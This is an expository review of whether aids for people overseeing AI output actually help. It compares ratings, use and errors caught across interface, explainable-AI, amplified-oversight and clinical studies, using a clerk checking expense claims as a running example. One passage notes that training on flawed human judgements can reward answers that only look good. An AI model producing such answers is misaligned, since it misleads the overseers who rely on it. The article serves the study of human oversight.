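# Do oversight aids help? What overseers say, what they use and what errors they catch

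## Overseers, their aids and three ways to judge an aid

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces and then accepts, rejects or corrects it. Companies that train chatbots pay raters to judge whether the models' answers are accurate and safe. Radiologists and other clinicians weigh the suggestions of decision-support software before they make a diagnosis. Programmers review code that a model wrote, and some people review the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or visiting websites.

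Overseers seldom have to work from the output alone. An oversight aid is anything a tool shows them to help them judge that output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fairly full set of aids for checking whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models are accurate. Their assistant splits a sentence into its claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, writes some reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Jain and colleagues run the assistant 50 times on the same sentence, and the score is the share of valid runs that agree with the most common verdict. A designer can show raters all of this or only part of it. Other aids show more of the model's own working, such as its chain of thought (the intermediate text it writes before its answer) or a log of everything an agent did.

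In a simple example, a clerk in an accounts department checks expense claims. An AI system fills in the amounts from photographs of receipts, and the clerk approves or corrects each one. Next to the amount, the software can show a confidence score or an enlarged strip of the receipt with the digits that the system read. The clerk's manager wants to know whether the strip helps.

### Three measures

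The manager can ask overseers about an aid. Stated usefulness is what they say in ratings, rankings or preferences, such as "four out of five" or "I'd rather have the strip than the score".

The manager can also watch what the clerk does with the strip. This measures use, meaning whether an overseer opens an aid, looks at it, or changes a decision because of it. Use is different from reliance, which means acting on the AI's output. A clerk who approves every amount without looking at the strip is relying on the AI (over-relying, where the amount is wrong) but not using the aid. Another clerk may use the strip constantly, mostly to overrule the system.

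The slower way is to count errors. Error-catching gain is how much an aid improves people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, compared with working without it. Suppose the manager slips 20 known mistakes into 200 claims. Clerks flag 12 of the 20 on average without the strip and 16 with it, so the hit rate rises from 60% to 80%. Clerks who had only become more suspicious would also flag more, so the manager has to count false alarms too, the correct amounts that clerks flag as wrong. If clerks flag 9 of the 180 correct amounts both with and without the strip, the strip helped. If false alarms rose from 9 to 50, the extra catches came more from suspicion than from the strip. Researchers separate the two with d′, a measure of discrimination, which is how well a person tells wrong from right apart from any general tendency to accept or reject.

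Any two of the three measures can disagree. A clerk might rate the strip highly but approve claims too quickly to read it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap. People's estimates of how often human advisers erred followed the advisers' actual track records, but their reliance on those advisers did not.

The best example of an aid that people used heavily and were worse off for comes from a naval simulation with no AI adviser. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 people watch a map of about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as a plane losing height or crossing a range ring. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for half a minute or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. One group had only the map. Another also had a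 button that replayed the missed period at 20 times normal speed, and they pressed it more than 30 times a session, as often in the last session as in the first. After an interruption, the people with the replay button took 32 seconds to report each change that had happened during it, compared with 23 seconds for the people with no tool, and they reported only half of those changes. Another group had CHEX, a table in which the software logged each change as it happened, and they missed no changes.

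The groups were small, about seven people each. Replay slowed its users, but they did not reliably miss more changes than the people with the bare map. St. John and colleagues admit that their evidence for people's faith in replay is anecdotal, but they did collect ratings of mental workload. Participants rated the work as lighter with CHEX and with red triangles that marked the changed aircraft, and those two tools also produced the fewest misses. People's workload ratings were therefore a good guide to which tools helped, while their use of replay was misleading. The triangles showed that something had changed but not what, so people guessed and made more wrong reports than any other group, which is the kind of fault that counting false alarms is meant to reveal.

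An aid can also help people who would rather have something else. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reviews a series of studies for the US Navy in which users preferred miniature three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft to flat military symbols, and expected to do better with them. But in tests of naming, memory and visual search, they identified more ships and aircraft when they used the symbols. Many aircraft look alike in a realistic picture, and a tilted picture makes it hard to tell a plane's heading from its dive angle. Participants in an earlier test of CHEX also underestimated how much it would help, though it cut response times by as much as 80%. Smallman and St. John argue that people overrate displays that look like the world and underrate dull tables because seeing feels complete and effortless. The clerk who asks the manager to switch off the ugly strip may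 be making the same mistake.

### Three levels of comparison

Whether ratings and performance agree depends on what is compared. One option is for the manager to compare across people, checking whether, among clerks who all have the strip, those who rate it higher use it more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar comparison, with a correlation of .26 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they used its explanations. Reported reliance therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in use.

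A study could instead compare several aids to see whether the one clerks like best is also the one with which they catch the most errors. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, made this kind of comparison with weather maps. Extra variables on a map slowed students down and led to more errors, yet the students still favoured complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Professional meteorologists were just as likely to prefer the realistic maps, and more likely than students to add weather variables they didn't need. They too were slower and less accurate with the complex maps.

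Or the manager could check whether a single clerk is right more often on the receipts where the strip seemed helpful.

These three ways of judging an aid measure different things, and their results can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Two clerks, Ana and Ben, each check 100 claims with the strip and mark after every claim whether the strip helped.

| | Right where the strip "helped" | Right where it "did not help" | Right overall |
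|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 91 of 100 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 78 of 100 |
| Both | 83 of 100 (83%) | 86 of 100 (86%) | 169 of 200 |

Each clerk does better on the claims where they found the strip helpful. But Ben, who found it helpful four times as often, is the worse judge, so an analyst who pools all 200 claims will find that "helped" goes with slightly worse decisions. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that it is more common than psychologists assume, and that it is most likely when someone carries a conclusion from one level to another, such as from a population to the individuals in it. In the paper's stock example, people who work fast also tend to be accurate, yet any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes.

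The table also doesn't show whether the strip is better than the confidence score or than no aid at all. Perhaps Ana ticked "helped" on receipts that were easy to read anyway. To find out, the manager would have to compare clerks who have the strip with clerks who don't, or with the same clerks on claims where the manager has withheld it.

In real data, the level of analysis often changes the size of a relation without reversing its direction. In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, Sauro and Lewis (2009) gathered 97 data sets from 90 usability tests, in which people try out a product while someone records their times, errors and satisfaction. Higher satisfaction went with fewer errors. When users rated their satisfaction straight after each task, its correlation with errors averaged −.33 between users on the same task. It was −.52 between tasks done by the same user and −.61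 between the average scores of whole tasks. A single rating at the end of the test correlated with errors at only −.16.

None of those figures shows whether people do better with the product they like better, which is what a buyer would want to know. Nearly all of the tests included only one product.

### From interface design to the supervision of AI

The dispute over preference and performance began in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and displays. In 1993 Robert Bailey argued for keeping the two apart, and in 1995 Andre and Wickens published "When users want what's NOT best for them". Nielsen and Levy, who reviewed 57 studies, were more hopeful. They found that in about three quarters of cases people preferred the interface they performed best with, according to *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007). MeasuringU's *Do Users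 Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* gives the correlation from that work as .44.

Hornbæk and Law then requested the raw data for 386 papers and got 73 usable sets. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness (mostly error rates) and satisfaction, the two correlated at .164. The relation was positive in 86% of those studies, but it was weak. The apparent conflict with Nielsen and Levy is partly a difference in level of analysis. Nielsen and Levy compared whole interfaces, while Hornbæk and Law analyzed individual people and, where the data allowed, individual tasks, which adds a lot of noise. In Hornbæk and Law's data, error rates were about 13% on the interfaces people preferred and 18% on the ones they didn't. Preference therefore carries some information about performance, although in Nielsen and Levy's collection the preferred interface was not the better performer about one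 time in four.

It also matters when people are asked for their ratings. In *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, Raghavan and Perlman (2000) had people look up answers in four ways: online or on paper, with or without links between related items. Participants rated their confidence as they gave each answer, and their confidence was higher when the answer was right. Afterwards they rated the online versions as clearly more accurate than the paper ones, although accuracy had been between 76% and 78% in all four. Because accuracy varied so little, this is weak evidence that later ratings mislead in general, but it is still a problem for anyone who collects only those ratings. Raghavan and Perlman point out that the later ratings alone would have made the designer's guesses about speed look perfect, although the actual times did not support them.

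Explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why a model gave its output, had the same problem. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports that the field's early experiments with people mostly measured interpretability, trust and satisfaction. It measured decisions instead, and found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them more than the prediction alone did. Later papers at least acknowledge the difference. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a review that treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related but not interchangeable, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites reviews that warn against using self-reported trust as a stand-in for changes in decisions. One of its examples is a study of radiologists who thought less of identical advice when it was labelled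 as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

In the newest setting, AI helps people supervise AI. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, and as the tasks get harder, unaided raters get more of those judgements wrong. Training may then reward answers that only look good. Jain and colleagues use the term "Amplified Oversight" for trying to fix this by giving overseers AI assistance. The assistant can also be wrong, so the form of the aid matters. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters relied too much on displays that included the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence. They judged better when to trust the aid if they saw only search results and quotations.

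People who build oversight tools have to decide which of these displays to switch on, and they will tend to improve whatever number they track. A team that tracked users' confidence would have been pleased with the explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which raised confidence while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. A team that tracked how often users followed the AI would have liked the explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where reliance rose, largely on cases the AI got wrong. Counting errors would have revealed both problems, but it takes more work because somebody has to know the right answers first. Jain and colleagues needed trusted labels for 1,918 sentences. The accounts manager can ask the clerks what they think of the strip in a minute, but to count errors, the manager has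 to plant mistakes in the claims, keep a list of them, and take the strip away from some of the clerks for a while.

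## What a rating of usefulness measures

The manager can ask the clerks different questions about the strip, and each measures something different. "Does the strip help you find mistakes?" measures usefulness, "Do you like having it?" measures satisfaction, and "Would you rather have the strip or the score?" measures preference. Other common questions are about whether the clerk trusts the software, whether they understand how it reads receipts, and how sure they are that a particular amount is right, rather than about the strip itself. Researchers call all of these subjective measures, but they are distinct and easy to confuse. A clerk could sensibly enjoy the strip, distrust the software and feel unsure about the amount.

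### Six kinds of question

Usefulness is the hardest of these to judge. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked people how far they agreed that "Without the agent's explanations, the scenarios would have been tougher." To answer, people have to imagine doing the same work without the explanations and know what affected their decisions. The same questionnaire used statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" to measure satisfaction, which people can rate without making that comparison.

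In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed people two sets of instructions for solving a problem and asked which would help them solve it faster and more accurately. A preference question like this makes people choose, so the answer ranks the two sets without showing whether either is useful.

Trust questions are about the AI system. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) used the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations". A high score is desirable only if the algorithm is trustworthy.

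In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) used a seven-point scale to measure how well people felt they understood a model, and told them what the points meant. People at level 1 think they can name the facts the model has access to. People at level 7 think they know how much each fact counts and how the facts interact.

A confidence rating is about the overseer's own verdict, usually on a single case, so a researcher can check it against the right answer. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without explanations from a language model, and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. On average, the two rose together, unlike in the experiment on calibrated reliance, where only confidence rose.

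Which aid gets the better rating can also depend on the question people are asked. *Perceived System Predictability* reports an experiment in which 200 people studied a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. Some saw a heatmap of how much each word had counted towards the label, and others saw the same information as a bar chart. Compared with the people who saw bar charts, those who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable but trusted it less. The format made no detectable difference to how well people predicted the labels.

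In the same experiment, people who trusted the program more made worse predictions. People who found it more predictable made slightly better ones, but only after a statistical adjustment for trust and other factors. Without that adjustment, the correlation between finding the program predictable and predicting correctly was .05.

The timing of the questions also varies. Balepur and colleagues asked for preferences before anyone had used the instructions, so the answers were predictions. Shymanski and colleagues gave people their questionnaire at the end, after a test that showed them their mistakes. Chromik and colleagues asked the same question up to five times in one session, and the answers changed a good deal.

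### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can test what affects a rating by giving people an explanation that contains no information, which psychologists call a placebic explanation. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, which Eiband and colleagues summarise. A researcher approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to go first. When the request was small, at five pages, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher's only reason was having to make copies, which is why anyone uses a copying machine, 93% agreed.

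Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother, ten with no explanations, ten with real ones and ten with placebic ones, such as a note that the app needed her details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The median answer to the statement about trusting the algorithm was 3 out of 5 with no explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. Real and placebic explanations had the same median on most of the other statements about trust and understanding. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations picked it, and nobody in the group without them did.

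Groups of ten are too small to show that real and placebic explanations are equally convincing, and the lunch question had no right answer. In an experiment that Shymanski and colleagues describe, Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations raised trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had.

Testing whether people rate an empty explanation as highly as a useful one requires a task with right answers, such as the chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). When a player made a wrong move during practice, the software recommended the best one. Some players also read a placebic (empty) explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others read what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which told them, for instance, that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. In a later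 test without help, players who had read actionable explanations scored higher than those who had read placebic ones, but the two groups' ratings of satisfaction and of the explanations' power did not differ reliably. The researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. That is a large share, but it was about the same in each group.

*Beyond Satisfaction* repeats the comparison with a task few people know. In the United States, people can start claiming their Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70, and the best age depends on how long they will live, whether they are married and what each spouse has earned. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people online and split them into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten made-up cases and saw the best answer after each. The first group saw only that answer. The second also read a placebic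 message, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The third instead read an actionable message, for example that this person will live long and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Then all three groups did ten new cases without help, for a bonus that shrank with each year of error.

In the test, people who had read actionable explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. The actionable group clearly did better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group with no explanations was statistically significant for the bonus but not for the error in years. The placebic group did no better than the group with no explanations.

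The questionnaire was much less sensitive than the test to the difference between the groups. Satisfaction with the software was practically the same in the placebic and actionable groups, and an equivalence test confirmed that the difference was under half a point on the seven-point scale. People who had read actionable explanations gave slightly higher ratings to the practice session and to how well the explanations helped them understand, but the results neither confirmed nor ruled out a real difference on either rating. The groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in test error, judging by the published means and test statistics, but by only 0.3 in the rating of how well the explanations helped and 0.04 in satisfaction with the software.

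Another problem is that nobody in these experiments saw both kinds of explanation. Someone who has read only empty messages may not realise that better ones exist. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for chatbots. People who saw one answer at a time trusted it just as much when its explanation was unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect how the model had reached the answer. Perhaps people would do better if they could compare explanations.

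### Choosing between two plans

Balepur and colleagues had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, a mix of multi-step mathematics problems and trivia questions that require several facts. Each plan listed what to work out and in what order but never gave an answer. In total, 126 people made 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one.

In each round, a person read a question and its two plans and picked the one they expected to help more, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search tool, and had three minutes to find the answer. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took.

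Some people are better at puzzles than others, so raw success rates would partly reflect who happened to get which plan. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each combination of question and plan as a test item, and models the chance that a person gets it right as

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the item, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty to model how long people took on the items they answered correctly. Two items with the same question differ only in the plan, so the plan in the item with the lower β is more helpful.

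Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would give 50%, and in Nielsen and Levy's interface studies the figure was about 75%.

These percentages probably understate how well people could tell which plan was better. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the estimate of which was better must sometimes be wrong, and these errors pull the agreement towards 50%. But Balepur and colleagues also ran a simpler check that avoids this problem. The software assigned plans at random, so they could compare how people did with the plan they had picked and with the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed rarely differed. This also counts against the idea that each person knew which plan suited them and the majority vote hid this.

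Models did not judge the plans much better. GPT-4o, asked the same question as the human participants, picked the more helpful plan 59% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia. Balepur and colleagues also tested six reward models, which developers train, mostly on people's preferences, to score a chatbot's answers. These picked the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time in mathematics and 51% to 53% in trivia. Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models are better at predicting what people prefer than what helps them. Their trivia results clearly support this, as all six models matched people's preferences (60% to 66% of the time) more often than they picked the more helpful plan. In mathematics, only two of the six did. The best guide to which trivia plan helped people more was how well a GPT-4o agent did with each plan. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked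 better for people 63% of the time.

The study has two limits for anyone choosing an oversight aid. First, people gave their preferences before they had used either plan, whereas a clerk who has worked with both the strip and the score for a month has much more experience to judge from. Second, the participants were solving problems, not deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. The study shows that people are bad at predicting which instructions will help them, and the same may or may not be true of aids for catching errors.

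### Why a poor aid can feel helpful

People's preferences did not follow helpfulness, but they partly followed simple features of the plans. Balepur and colleagues checked five, including the number of steps, the length of each step and how many words a plan shared with the question. Together these explained 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences, but almost none of the variation in helpfulness for mathematics and about 5% for trivia. People preferred short plans, and in trivia, plans with fewer and shorter steps did help more. They also preferred trivia plans that repeated the question's wording, but this made no reliable difference to how well people did.

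Balepur and colleagues then read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the worse plan. Some plans had flaws that only appeared in use. One told people to find an answer with a single search, and the search tool sent someone to the wrong page. Other plans just sounded better. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred the plan that mentioned his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films", but five of them typed the phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*. Familiarity also seems to matter. On a basketball problem, most people chose the plan that added up a player's points over the whole season before dividing by the number of games. Only 30% of those who followed it were right at the first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the less usual plan of working out a single game. These explanations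 are informed guesses, since Balepur and colleagues did not vary the wording or the method to test them.

Several of the cases fit the more general idea that people take ease of reading (psychologists call it fluency) as a sign of quality. *Perceived System Predictability* describes a related classroom experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. Students learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. An aid that makes overseers work harder could get poor ratings for the same reason.

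There is a weak parallel in language models. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked two models to judge how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with one written for a different week, while accuracy stayed between 45% and 48%. The differences in confidence are tiny and the judges weren't people, but any relevant-sounding text seems to have raised confidence slightly.

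People also overestimate how well they understand things, especially how things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their own knowledge lower once they had to explain a device or a natural phenomenon. Chromik and colleagues summarise four likely causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They can name the parts of a system and mistake that for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea what a complete explanation would look like, so they don't notice that theirs is incomplete. And most people get little practice explaining complicated things.

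Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explanations of AI. They showed people a table of loan requests with a model's prediction of how likely each borrower was to default. In the explained version, red and blue shading showed which facts about the borrower had pushed the prediction up or down. In the larger of their two studies, 107 people rated their understanding of the model at five points:

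| Stage | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On average they got 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test did not lower their ratings, but seeing the results did, and the ratings ended up below where they had been before any explanation. In a smaller study, 40 people did the tasks on a video call with a researcher. They spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations, and their ratings fell earlier, when they had to write down how the model worked. So writing out an explanation may expose the illusion only when people put some effort into it.

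Part of the final drop in confidence may be disappointment. The test was hard, and no comparison group took it without first seeing the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost confidence the explanations had created. Still, people failed most of a test without noticing. Many overseers are in the same position, because nobody tells them which of their approvals were wrong.

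Comparing ratings from before and after an explanation can understate how useful people found it. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024) rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after they studied explanations of it, but told the researchers that their understanding had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they held themselves to a higher standard the second time.

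Finally, people may give an aid credit for their own success. In the Social Security experiment, the software showed people their error and bonus after every choice in the test, so they knew how well they had done when they filled in the questionnaire. People who made smaller errors were happier with the practice session (a correlation of −.39 between error and rating) and thought the explanations more powerful (−.32). Satisfaction with the software itself was almost unrelated to error. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people's ratings reflected their own performance more than the quality of the explanations.

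That is plausible, but the correlations have other possible causes. One statement in the practice rating was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and anyone who has just done well has good reason to agree with it. People who got more help from the explanations would also have done better and rated them higher, in which case the ratings were accurate. A researcher could separate these possibilities by telling some people at random that they had done well and checking whether they then rated the explanations higher.

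The manager also has trouble choosing when to ask the clerks about the strip. If they already know how many planted mistakes they caught, their opinion of it will partly reflect their score. If they don't know yet, they may say that they understand the software much better than they do.

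## What counts as using an aid, and whether ratings follow use

Instead of asking the clerks about the strip, the manager could watch how they use it. Researchers have at least five ways to measure use, and a clerk can score high on one and low on another.

| Measure | What the manager counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | How often the clerk clicks to enlarge the strip | The clerk may not read it |
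| Looking | How long the clerk's eyes rest on it | The clerk may misread it or ignore it |
| Agreement rate | How often the clerk enters the AI's amount | The clerk may have read the same amount anyway |
| Switch rate | How often the clerk drops a first answer for the AI's | The clerk may have switched without help from the strip |
| Weight of advice | How far the clerk moves from a first estimate towards the AI's | The same, and small gaps distort it |

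Whether clerks open the strip or look at it measures use of the strip. Agreement, switching and weight of advice measure reliance on the AI's answer, so these measures are evidence about the strip only if they differ between clerks who have it and clerks who don't.

Definitions of the switch rate vary too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines it as the share of all decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Other researchers calculate the share only among decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's. If a clerk's first reading differs from the software's on 20 of 100 claims, and the clerk adopts the software's reading on 7 of those, the switch rate is 7% by the first definition and 35% by the second.

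Agreement is the easiest measure to misread, because people can reach the same answer as an aid without being influenced by it. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 73% of the time. Participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction got 67% of those initial answers right. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would agree in about 58% of cases (0.67 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.27) without any influence. Agreement across the whole experiment was 73%, so most of it could have been coincidence.

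### Weight of advice

For amounts, doses and forecasts, people can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a clerk reads a faded receipt as $40, the software suggests $60, and the clerk settles on $55, then the weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. The score is 0 if the clerk ignores the advice and 1 if the clerk adopts it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this is the only common measure of reliance that suits numerical estimates.

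The formula can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. Suppose the clerk first reads $58, the software suggests $60, and the clerk then rereads the receipt and settles on $50. The weight of advice is then −4, and a single claim like this would outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. If the first reading and the advice are identical, the formula divides by zero.

Researchers therefore trim their data, and how they do so affects the results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. People's average weight of advice was 0.38 for a company's AI and 0.41 for a personal AI. The weights were 0.65 and 0.55 under a different calculation, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. The margins of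 error are wide, so the change of order may be due to chance, but the figure for the company's AI rose by about 70%.

Setting negative values to 0 also hides people who move away from the advice, because they then look the same as people who ignored it. This is a serious problem when evaluating an oversight aid, which is partly meant to steer people away from bad advice.

### Whether people open an explanation

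Many people don't look at an AI's explanations when they have a choice. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, deciding on real $10,000 loans, and could see an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. The study had 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. About 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

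Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the predictions but more likely to skip the explanations, especially after hearing that the explanations could involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than people whose pay did not depend on the outcome. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

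Participants who saw that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. So at least some participants seem to have left the explanation closed because it might have changed their decision, which Chan describes as willful ignorance. A manager who counted only clicks would conclude that the explanation was useless to these people, even though they may have avoided it because it was informative. A clerk who gets a bonus for clearing claims quickly has a similar reason not to enlarge the strip.

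Other people skip explanations because they underestimate them. In a second experiment, which involved no conflict over fairness, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations that would have made their judgements more accurate. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people in general seek or avoid information according to how they expect it to affect their actions, feelings and understanding. They are therefore likely to skip an explanation if they expect it to change nothing, even if they are wrong.

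By contrast, people pressed the naval replay button constantly but were slower with it. Opening rates can therefore overstate or understate how much an aid helps.

### Where people look

Eye-trackers record where a person's gaze rests and for how long. They can show when someone opens an explanation but never reads it, without relying on anyone's memory. But *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people's attention to explanations depended on how surprising the explanations were, so average looking time can mislead. A clerk might glance at the strip on 95 routine claims and study it closely on the five odd ones, and the average over all 100 would make the strip look neglected.

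What people look at besides the aid also matters. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 X-rays with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was right on 18 and wrong on 6. Half of the participants also had a button that opened a card naming a part of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there, but giving no verdict.

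When the AI was wrong, people with the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3 for people without the card. The card made less difference when the AI was right, so the extra checking came mostly when there was an error to find, which is close to what a designer would want from an oversight aid.

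The effect on decisions was much smaller. People with the card rejected the wrong recommendations 56.5% of the time, and people without it 51.2%. That is 9 more rejections out of 168, and Han and colleagues do not count it as evidence of better diagnosis. They also warn that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty or a demanding screen. The wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, which may have been harder to read. Han and colleagues report no ratings of usefulness, so we can't tell whether people who valued the card checked more.

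*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. In the study, 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, saw six suggested changes to a shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Staff generally welcomed the reasons, though their questionnaire scores did not reliably change. They also looked at the reasons, spending about 24% of their viewing time on the part of the screen with the suggestions when reasons were shown and 19% when they were not. Yet they accepted almost the same number of suggestions, 4.50 with reasons and 4.44 without.

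The extra attention came from the shift plan, whose share of viewing time fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But the reasons may instead have distracted people from a check worth making. The study didn't score whether the accepted changes were good, so we can't tell which. Looking at an explanation can lead people to look at the evidence again, as the X-ray card did, or it can replace looking at the evidence.

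### Two studies of intensive-care doctors

Unlike these two eye-tracking studies, two experiments by a group at Imperial College London compared people's ratings of an explanation with their own use of it. Neither experiment found a correlation.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each made 16 prescriptions on a computer for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases came from real hospital records, and the first four were practice. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

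The experiment had four arms, and every doctor worked in all of them with different patients. In the baseline arm, doctors saw only the patient's data. In another, they also saw a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In the AI arm, they saw the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of about 17,000 patients. The last arm added an explanation that listed the five facts that contributed most to how the AI classified the patient. It did not cover why the AI recommended a particular dose for patients of that kind.

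Different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much each kind of information shifted the doses. Compared with the baseline, the AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85. For vasopressor, the two shifts were the same to two decimal places. The AI clearly influenced the doctors, but the experiment detected no additional effect from the explanation.

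Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with adherence, which Nagendran and colleagues measured as the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's when an explanation was present. Because of this result, they doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations with clinical experts.

But the doctors' average ratings were low, at 1.97 out of 5 among seniors and 2.22 among more junior doctors. Several said that the listed facts did not seem physiologically plausible. The explanations did very little to change prescriptions, so a hospital that relied on the average rating would have drawn the right conclusion about their effect. Individual doctors' ratings did not correlate with changes in their doses, but if an explanation hardly changes anyone's dose, there is little variation for the ratings to correlate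 with.

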